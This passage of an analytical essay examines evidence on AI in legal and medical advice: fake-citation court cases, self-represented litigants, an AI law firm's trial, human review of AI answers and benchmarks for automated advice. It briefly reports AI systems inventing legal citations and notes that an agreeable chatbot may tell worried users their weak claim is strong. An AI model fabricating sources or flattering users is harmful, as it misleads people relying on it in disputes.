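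That count comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

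More people may be using AI in court, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fake cases, so a threefold rise in less than ten months doesn't mean that AI invents citations more often than it used to. The database records only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without inventing anything.

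Researchers have measured hallucination rates directly, but mostly for older systems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. Those tools searched real legal databases before answering, which vendors had hoped would prevent hallucinations. In the newer test by Drozdov and colleagues, 4.3 percent of answers included every required point but failed because a link was invalid or didn't lead to the source the AI had named. The total share of answers with bad sources must be at least that high, because this figure excludes answers that also had other faults.

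Invented cases are among the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone can look a case up in a free database. The arguments Hicks warns of, which subtly hurt the client, are harder to spot. People without a lawyer usually lack the legal knowledge to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, or that an exception to a rule was missed.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants accounted for about 11 percent of American federal civil cases for two decades. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and found that the share had reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before AI to 41,490, while the number with lawyers hardly changed.

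Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in fairly simple cases, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes, with very little in patents or securities fraud. In all but six states, the 2025 number was higher than in any year before AI. This pattern would be expected if chatbots had made complaints easier to write, but everyone got access to them at about the same time, so there is no comparison group to confirm that explanation.

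Shah and Levy therefore checked the documents themselves for AI-written text. They ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms were very rare. The flagged share rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by self-represented people to show how many self-represented people use AI.

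The outcomes changed much less. The next table covers self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| How the case ended | Before AI | Since late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side clearly won | under 1% | under 1% |

A person suing without a lawyer is therefore about as unlikely to win as before. But far more people are suing, so the number of settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. AI may have helped these plaintiffs without improving anyone's odds, if many of them would otherwise have done nothing and the settlements were worth having.

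AI may have affected individual cases even though the overall odds stayed stable. Easier filing should attract weaker claims, which would lower the success rate, while better drafting should raise it, and the two effects could cancel out. The averages also include many people who didn't use AI. If a fifth of self-represented plaintiffs used it and their chance of settling rose from 20 to 30 percent, the overall settlement rate would rise by only 2 percentage points, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

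Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* compared complaints that seemed to be AI-written with others from the same period. It flagged them with a measure that combined three signs of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment, or 6.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

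AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. First-time filers wrote 79 percent of the flagged complaints and 70 percent of the others, and beginners may bring weaker cases. The flagged complaints are also probably newer on average, because AI use kept rising. The comparison covers only cases that had already ended, and the recent filings among them are mostly cases that ended quickly, often by dismissal. Still, neither federal study found that AI made self-represented people more likely to win.

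### What people ask chatbots about their disputes

Court records leave out people whose disputes never become lawsuits. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of these, or 16.3 percent, had used a chatbot for help with it. Use was highest among those aged 18 to 24, at 26 percent, and was 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64.

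Seventy-seven users shared their conversations. They most often asked about their rights and options, for example over faulty goods, rental deposits or dismissal from a job. Many wanted help drafting or improving a letter. After a bailiff contacted one person about council tax on a former home, they asked for a script for the phone call. Others used the chatbot to check on their own lawyers, including someone whose solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

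Some of them wanted reassurance as well as advice, and an agreeable chatbot may tell a worried person that their claim is strong when it isn't. JUSTICE has not yet studied the quality of the replies or what happened to the disputes. People also chose which conversations to share, so the 77 conversations are useful for learning what people ask but not how often they ask it.

The survey does help show what help these people would have had without AI. Only 6 percent of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Chatbot users as a group used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34 percent compared with 45 percent) but somewhat more likely to have used an advice charity or helpline. For most of them, the alternative to AI was therefore a mix of searches, friends and advice services.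 Most people with no other help are not using chatbots either.

### An AI law firm goes to trial

Garfield AI is an English law firm whose software helps clients recover debts of up to £10,000. The regulator for solicitors authorized it in May 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. A year later, the firm won its first trial. A freelance HR consultant used Garfield to write letters demanding unpaid fees and then to prepare and issue a claim, the Law Gazette reports. When the business she was suing counterclaimed, she used Garfield to respond. Shortly before the three-hour hearing, the firm brought in a junior barrister, Dominic Li. The judge awarded her the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

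The other side had solicitors and a barrister, so the AI's preparation was at least good enough to hold up against lawyers. But Li questioned the witnesses and argued the case in court, and in Lawyers Weekly's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* he calls trial advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The consultant may also have won because the business owed her the money, and one win gives almost no information about how much the AI improved her chances.

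She paid about £400 in AI fees, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, though that may not include the barrister's fee. At £200 an hour, £400 would buy two hours of a solicitor's time. Garfield says it has handled more than 600 claims and recovered nearly £500,000, or about £800 per claim, mostly through settlements. Few people would pay a lawyer by the hour to recover £800, so many of these clients would probably have written the letters themselves or given up.

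A randomized trial could measure how much tools like this help. Stanford researchers are running one with the Los Angeles Superior Court on a redesigned eviction notice, together with text-message reminders and free online access to court documents, but it doesn't test AI. Stanford Report's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes three AI projects the team is piloting next, none of which would replace a tenant's lawyer: a tool that helps court staff find legal errors before the court rules against a tenant who hasn't responded, one that directs people to suitable legal help, and an online system for resolving disputes.

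In 2023, 92 percent of landlords in Los Angeles eviction cases had a lawyer, compared with 14 percent of tenants. More than half of tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment, which a court gives when one side doesn't respond.

### When both sides get better

Even an AI that writes excellent legal documents might not help its users win, because their opponents can use it too. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that the value of legal work is often relative, since a client in a lawsuit needs a better case than the other side's. If AI improves both sides' work, each side may have to do more work to reach the same result.

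A simple model shows when gains cancel out. Suppose the facts favor neither side and the client's chance of winning is *q* / (*q* + *r*), where *q* is the quality of the work done for the client and *r* is the quality of the work done for the opponent. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Client | Opponent | Client's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Only the opponent uses AI and improves by half | 20 | 120 | 14% |
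| Both improve by half | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Both gain 20 points | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| The client gains 50 points and the opponent 10 | 70 | 90 | 44% |

When AI improves both sides by the same proportion, the only change is that the court has better documents to read. But this is no reason for any one person to refuse AI, because a client who gives it up while the opponent keeps it drops from 20 to 14 percent.

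Curl and colleagues offer a precedent in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but electronic records also multiplied, and lawyers could demand or deliver huge quantities of them to run up the other side's costs. In a survey of very large companies, average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to show that digitization caused the increase, and costs might have risen even more without it. The example shows only that savings can disappear in an adversarial system.

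The main reply is that the weaker side may gain more from AI. Shah and Levy reason that because lawyers already write adequate documents, AI improves their work less than it improves the work of someone who has never drafted a complaint. In the model, this would put self-represented people in one of the last two rows. Shah and Levy assume this difference rather than demonstrate it, but the assumption is plausible because a beginner has much more to learn from a chatbot than an expert does.

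In their court data, docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in the first 180 days had risen by the spring of 2025 by 38 percent in self-represented cases and 23 percent in cases with lawyers. This fits the idea that the weaker side gained more, but docket entries measure quantity, not quality. If quality had risen in the same way and mattered much, self-represented people should have started to win more often. They haven't, though an influx of weaker cases could have hidden an improvement.

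The stronger side also has advantages that a better chatbot won't remove. In Vals AI's 2025 study, the specialist products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for their sources, and lawyers are more likely to pay for them. A debt collector with thousands of similar cases can spread the cost of a good system over all of them. But AI lets a person without money file documents that a company must pay lawyers to answer. That could produce better settlements for people whether their claims are strong or weak, so the results wouldn't always be fairer.

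### A will, an undefended debt and a contested lawsuit

A client making a will has no opponent. The will has to be valid and carry out the client's wishes, and improving it doesn't make anyone else's will worse. Curl and colleagues name estate planning as an exception to their argument. Experts failed about a quarter of the wills in the English mystery-shopping study, so an AI that reduced the failure rate to 10% would help about 15 clients in every 100, even if everyone used it. A disappointed relative may contest the will later, but clear drafting should make the challenge less likely to succeed.

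According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70 percent of defendants in American debt collection lawsuits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but one of the options is "laches", a term few people know for a defense based on the creditor's unreasonable delay. A chatbot can explain the term and help fill in the form. Suppose this help led a third of the 70 defaulting defendants in every 100 to respond, and a fifth of those won or got the debt reduced. About five defendants in every 100 would be better off, largely regardless of how good the creditor's lawyers were.

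The benefit depends on reaching people who now ignore the court's letters. The JUSTICE survey suggests this will be difficult, since chatbot users were already looking for help in several places. Creditors can also use AI. American debt lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, while technology made it cheap to buy old debts and sue over them. If AI makes suing even cheaper, the number of undefended claims could grow even if a larger share of defendants respond. Once defendants respond regularly, creditors will also have a reason to prepare their cases better.

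The argument of Curl and colleagues fits contested lawsuits best, but not completely. Before anyone compares the two sides' arguments, a plaintiff has to meet the deadline, choose a court with power over the dispute and state facts that would justify a remedy if they were true. An opponent can point out a failure on any of these but can't make a sound complaint defective. Many self-represented plaintiffs fail at this stage. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 48 percent of the AI-flagged complaints that had ended did so before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Many complaints were inadequate from the start, and AI has not visibly fixed that, so defendants' use of AI is probably not the main reason for self-represented plaintiffs' low success rate.

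Once a case gets past this point, how the two sides compare matters much more. The opponent's work, as well as the client's, affects which witness the judge believes, how the lawyers question witnesses and what each side will accept in a settlement.

The average-professional benchmark therefore works for legal services with a fixed standard, such as drafting a will, filling in a form, answering a claim on time or stating settled law correctly. An AI that does these better than the average lawyer is better for the client, whatever other people use. The benchmark doesn't work for arguing a contested case or bargaining over money, where clients need to know how AI would do against their particular opponent. Contracts involve both kinds of work, because clear terms help both parties by preventing later disputes, while a lower price helps one at the other's expense.

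Even a good randomized trial would settle the question only temporarily for contested cases. If it found that AI helped tenants keep their homes, landlords' lawyers would have reason to change their methods, and later tenants might not do as well.

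## Whether a professional checking the AI makes the result better

Most of the studies so far compare AI with professionals, but hospitals and law firms usually want a professional to check the AI's work before a client relies on it. Professionals can correct bad advice, but they can't always tell which advice is good, so they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The arithmetic of overriding

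Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 4 of those errors but wrongly changes 6 of the 90 right answers. That leaves 10 − 4 + 6 = 12 errors, two more than if nobody had checked.

In general, let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. Checking reduces the number of errors only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which is the same as

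*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, here 9 to 1, so to reduce errors the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 6.7 percent of the right ones, a ratio of only 6. If a weaker AI made 30 errors in 100 cases, the odds would be 2.3 to 1, and the same reviewer would cut the errors to about 23. If a stronger AI made one error in 100, the ratio would have to be above 99.

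This is why Emanuel and his co-authors expect doctors to start making the AI's results worse. Their argument depends on reviewers not getting much better at spotting errors as the AI improves. Reviewers could get better if the remaining errors are bizarre and easy to notice, but subtle errors would make their job harder.

The same calculation is possible for real doctors, using counts from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, and could then change their own. They got 70.8 percent right at first and 82.6 percent after seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone got 87.5 percent.

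| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians avoided 34 percent of the AI's errors but ended up wrong in 10 percent of the cases where it was right. The ratio of these two rates was about 3, below the 7 they needed. In 48 cases, however, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, so a team that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 94 percent.

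The physicians had no reference books, which probably lowered their scores. But the AI was weak by 2026 standards, because it was built on a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The same system built on GPT-5 got 93 percent on a larger set of such questions, which would raise the required ratio to about 13.

### What the experiments on teams found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to pool results from very different tasks.

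| Human-AI team compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Humans alone, where humans were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. They explain the difference by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also good at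 judging when to trust the AI.

Picking the better side after seeing the results biases the comparison slightly against teams, because a lucky score makes a side more likely to be picked. That is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation. A larger limitation is that the evidence is mostly about people reviewing AI, which is just one way of working with it. In over 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did better than either side alone by 0.22 on average, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is too uncertain to be of much use.

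The same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) have since built *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of studies on generative AI only, which AI agents update as new studies appear. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. Teams of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Newer AI has therefore not changed the pattern, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone. Teams that divided the work did better than others, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

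*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and attributes that result to experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. The objection is reasonable, because people can hardly learn when to overrule an AI if nobody tells them which of their overrides were right. Chanda's physicians never found out, but many doctors and lawyers don't find out in practice either, so the experiments may be realistic in this respect.

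Results from medicine alone are similar. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies and found, according to Medical Economics, that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. This is milder than the 2024 finding that teams did worse. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review also found that teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

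### Doctors with language models

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same cases to 70 clinicians and a customized version of GPT-4, which compared its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed.

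| | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (averages) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

In the first trial, access to the AI hardly helped doctors, and those using it scored 16 points below the AI alone. In the second, access clearly helped, and the remaining gap between doctors using the AI and the AI alone could easily be due to chance. More than half of the physicians in the first trial had rarely or never used a chatbot, and they had to work out how to question it. In the second, an organizer showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. Much of the gap in the first trial therefore probably came from doctors getting too little out of the model, which training and better software can fix. Even so, the doctors in the second trial only caught up with the AI. Similarly, by 2025,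 physicians editing AI answers to health questions no longer improved them.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem with asking AI for a second opinion. They told the AI to analyze the case before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation may therefore just be seeing their own answer repeated.

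AI has also helped with decisions about treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Those scores came from rubrics, which can reward longer lists.

### Distrust and over-reliance

A professional can fail as a reviewer by trusting the AI too little or too much. According to epocrates, distrust of algorithms appears in 75 percent of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In Chanda's study, distrust did more damage than too much trust. The physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI had offered the right one, and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 17.

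Over-reliance does more damage when the AI is often wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The errors lowered scores by 14 points after adjustment. If they affected only the three altered cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because everyone had taken it.

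Experience only partly protects professionals from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among beginners. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice.

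Fixing one failure without making the other worse is hard. Doctors who learn to trust the AI more will spoil fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones, so *c* and *f* fall together. The ratio between them has to improve, which requires some sign of when the AI is wrong. Citations might provide one, but they can also mislead. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, but a misleading citation seems to be worse than none.

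### Sepsis treatment with imperfect advice

Doctors can also do something more useful than accept or reject advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated all 14 to 16 treatment options for each case.

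The AI was a prediction model rather than a language model. It looked up similar past patients and favored the treatments that were followed by the fewest deaths. On 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what doctors had done, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice and withheld it in one case to see how physicians performed without it.

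| Advice | Physicians chose a best treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, though a single recommendation came fairly close. The single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid.

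Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose something one step away from it, such as the same fluids with different drugs, and these choices were much more likely to be right than ones further away. Some said the AI had made them think harder about the patient. The override formula leaves this out because it assumes the reviewer only corrects or spoils a finished answer. The result still fits the meta-analyses, since the physicians were better than this AI to begin with. It is weak evidence about what would happen with an AI better than they were.

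### The chess analogy

People who expect AI alone to win often point to chess. Medical Economics dates the last win by an unaided human over an unaided computer to 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory. For some years after 2005, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams.

Chess shows that people who can contribute today may not be able to later. But in chess the computer has all the information the human has, the rules never change, the result is clear within hours, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. A doctor may notice that the patient is confused or smells of alcohol, and a lawyer may know that a witness is unreliable. If nobody has entered such facts in the file, a better model won't have them either. Legal disputes also don't always produce a result that shows who gave good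 advice.

Chess is therefore a better guide to tasks where all the relevant information is already provided, such as reading a scan or answering a research question, than to tasks where someone has to find the facts. In one respect, chess even favors human reviewers. Players had an unusually good chance to learn when to overrule the computer, because they soon found out whether doing so had lost them the game, but AI still surpassed them.

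### What a professional can still add

Counting errors ignores how serious they are. Suppose one of the four errors that the reviewer corrected in the opening example would have killed a patient, while each of the six she introduced led to an unnecessary blood test. Her checking was then clearly worthwhile, even though it left more errors. That a reviewer may prevent the most serious errors is probably the best argument for oversight, but most of the team experiments can't test it because they measure average performance.

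But rare disasters are hard to catch. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers caught a median of 71 percent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 percent when an AI had failed to flag them. Checking only the final answer may not be enough. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found that AI can make unsafe decisions even when it reaches the correct diagnosis, and that corrections helped only when they contained clinical content.

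Anyone who sees one patient at a time will miss some of an AI's failures. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The doctors receiving its alerts had no way to notice this. A regular audit of results would have caught the problem much sooner than asking each doctor to be more careful.

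Professionals can also examine the patient, which gives them information the AI lacks, and they can be held responsible for the outcome. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* points out that AI "cannot bear responsibility." But someone can be accountable without approving every answer. Hospitals are responsible for their laboratory machines, even though no doctor recalculates each result. If a doctor signs off hundreds of answers without time to check them, patients can hold the doctor responsible for errors but are not much better protected from them.

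Having professionals divide the work with AI may be more promising than having them review all of it. In one group of a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support reduced their reading work by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added, but proponents of autonomous AI concede that AI has not reliably beaten radiologists.

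Teams of professionals and AI may also do well at writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals judged explanations of end-of-life care. An estimated 85 percent of the physician-revised AI drafts earned a high rating, compared with 65 percent of the explanations by physicians alone and 53 percent of those by AI alone. The AI alone was no better than the physicians, so this is another case where the meta-analyses would lead us to expect a gain from combining the two.

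### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign real patients to AI alone, a professional alone or both together, and each consultation would start from the first question rather than a finished summary. A fourth group could test dividing the tasks between the AI and the professional. The trial should use a current model and professionals who have worked with it for months and learned how their overrides turned out. A clinician would watch the AI-only conversations and step in if a patient was in danger, and the researchers would count each intervention as a failure of AI alone.

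A trial should mainly measure how patients fare, including serious harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead. Detecting differences in patient outcomes requires a large trial. If treatment fails in 2 percent of cases and the largest acceptable shortfall is half a percentage point, the earlier formula gives about 12,300 patients per group, or 37,000 for three groups. The Kenyan trial analyzed about 9,300 patients and had no AI-only group. A legal version of the trial could use wills or answers to debt claims, and experts could look for flaws that clients would miss.

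Researchers should also record what the AI and the professional each advised before seeing the other's answer. They could then calculate *c* and *f*, which would stay useful after the model was out of date. If *c* were 20 times *f*, checking would reduce errors as long as the AI was wrong in more than about one case in 21. A hospital could track the AI's error rate on a sample of cases and stop routine checking when the rate fell below that level, unless the errors reviewers still caught were much more harmful than the ones they introduced. It would need to remeasure the ratio periodically, because a newer model's errors may be harder to spot.

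## How good automated advice must be, and how authorities test it

A good trial could show whether AI gives better advice than professionals. Whether a client should use it, or a state should allow it, also depends on what the client would otherwise do.

### Four marks

People who ask whether AI is good enough may be measuring it against any of four marks:

- the best professional, meaning what the ablest practitioners achieve
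- the average professional
- the licensing minimum, the lowest standard at which a regulator lets people practice
- the outside option, which is what the client would get without the AI

AI may reach the licensing standard, the level of the average professional and the 90th percentile years apart. In the invented example at the start, AI scored 50 points and gained 5 a year. It needed 2 years to reach the average professional and 4.6 to reach the 90th percentile. If the pass mark for a licensing exam is 40, AI improving at that pace would have qualified two years before the example begins.

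The outside option has no fixed place in this order, so beating it is not always easy. It may be close to the best professional for someone whose sister is a tax lawyer, or a web search for someone who can't afford a lawyer. It can even be better than the average professional, since a patient whose sore throat will clear up anyway is better off waiting than taking antibiotics from a careless doctor. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues more generally that poor care can be worse than none, because a wrong diagnosis or treatment does harm of its own.

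### People who get no professional help

In a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* essay titled "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have," Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal *NEJM AI*, proposes existing health care as the benchmark for AI. Many people have very little health care to compare AI with. Cohen (2026), in *Get In and Go*, puts the number of Americans without basic primary care at more than 100 million.

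Surveys suggest that fewer people lack a primary care provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites national estimates of 9.7 to 25 percent of adults, or roughly 26 to 66 million people, and an estimate of 22.1 percent for Utah. These estimates clearly use different definitions, and people without a regular doctor can still go to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. For many of them, the alternative to automated advice is a hurried clinician who doesn't know them or have their records.

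In law, the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that supports civil legal aid for low-income Americans, reported in 2022 that 1.9 million requests for help arrive each year and that half go unmet for lack of resources. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) quotes two experts who draw opposite conclusions from this shortage. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, thinks policymakers should consider that an imperfect tool may be the only way some people can get through their case. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts says that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice."

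Engstrom and Souza could both be right, but about different tools. Engstrom's argument requires the AI to be better than what people without lawyers have now, and Souza's warning applies when it isn't. The federal court data don't help much in deciding between them, since self-represented people win about as rarely as they did before AI.

### A $5,000 claim and a $50,000 claim

The choice of benchmark can change the decision. Suppose a client has a 70 percent chance of winning a claim with a lawyer who charges $2,500, a 55 percent chance with an AI that costs $20, and a 30 percent chance alone. The expected value of each option is the chance of winning times the size of the claim, minus the cost.

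| Size of claim | With the lawyer | With AI | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,730 | $1,500 |
| $16,500 | $9,050 | $9,055 | $4,950 |
| $50,000 | $32,500 | $27,480 | $15,000 |

The AI is much worse than the lawyer, yet it is the best choice for the $5,000 claim. The lawyer would raise the chance of winning by 15 percentage points, which is worth $750 on a claim of that size, and charges $2,480 more. For the $50,000 claim, the same 15 points are worth $7,500 and the lawyer is the better choice. The switch comes where the extra chance of winning just pays for the extra cost:

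($2,500 − $20) / (0.70 − 0.55) = about $16,500.

Without the AI, clients with claims above $6,250 would have hired the lawyer and those with smaller claims would have represented themselves. The AI attracts clients from both groups, and those with smaller claims win more often with it. Clients with claims between $6,250 and $16,500 win less often, because they no longer have a lawyer, but they save more than they lose. A researcher who looked only at win rates would wrongly conclude that the AI had harmed this second group.

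The threshold rises as the AI improves:

| AI's chance of winning | Claims for which the lawyer is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 45% | above $9,920 |
| 55% | above about $16,500 |
| 65% | above $49,600 |
| 69% | above $248,000 |
| 70% | none |

Little changes when AI reaches the average lawyer's 70 percent, because nearly everyone with an ordinary claim would have switched to AI already. For most clients in this example, the date when AI becomes clearly better than handling a claim alone matters much more than the date when it overtakes the average professional.

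Advice that is better than the average professional's can still be the wrong choice. Suppose the AI's win rate improves to 75 percent, but the client knows an excellent lawyer who wins 90 percent of such cases and also charges $2,500. The gap is again 15 points, so this lawyer is the better choice for any claim above about $16,500.

The comparison also depends on how lawyers charge. If the average lawyer wins 70 percent of the time and takes a third of the winnings instead of a fixed fee, the client receives 46.7 percent of the claim on average. The AI, which wins 55 percent of the time, is then better for every claim above $240. To compete on large claims, the lawyer would need to win more than 82.5 percent of the time.

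This arithmetic leaves out a lot. Opponents may also use AI, which matters in disputes because the outcome depends on how each side's advice compares with the other's. Clients also care about more than the average result. On a $20,000 claim, hiring the lawyer leaves the client $520 better off on average, but a client who would miss the rent after losing both the case and the $2,500 fee might sensibly choose the AI.

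### What the averages leave out

One AI model can make the same mistake for everyone who asks. Suppose a million clients ask about the same court deadline. If they ask lawyers, who independently get it wrong 1 percent of the time, about 10,000 clients get a wrong answer, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300. If they all ask one AI, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1 percent chance that all million do. The average number of wrong answers is 10,000 in both cases, but courts and insurers could cope with 10,000 scattered mistakes far more easily than with a million at once.

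A shared mistake is also easier to find and fix. If someone notices it after 1,000 clients and the developer corrects the model, the average number of wrong answers falls from 10,000 to 10. So whether repetition makes AI more or less dangerous than professionals depends on how soon people notice mistakes. They notice a missed court deadline within weeks, but a badly drafted will may go unnoticed for decades while the same model drafts thousands more.

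A second opinion is also less useful when both advisers rely on the same model, because they can repeat the same mistake. If two lawyers each independently miss a problem 10 percent of the time, both miss it in 1 percent of cases. If they rely on the same model, both could miss it in as many as 10 percent.

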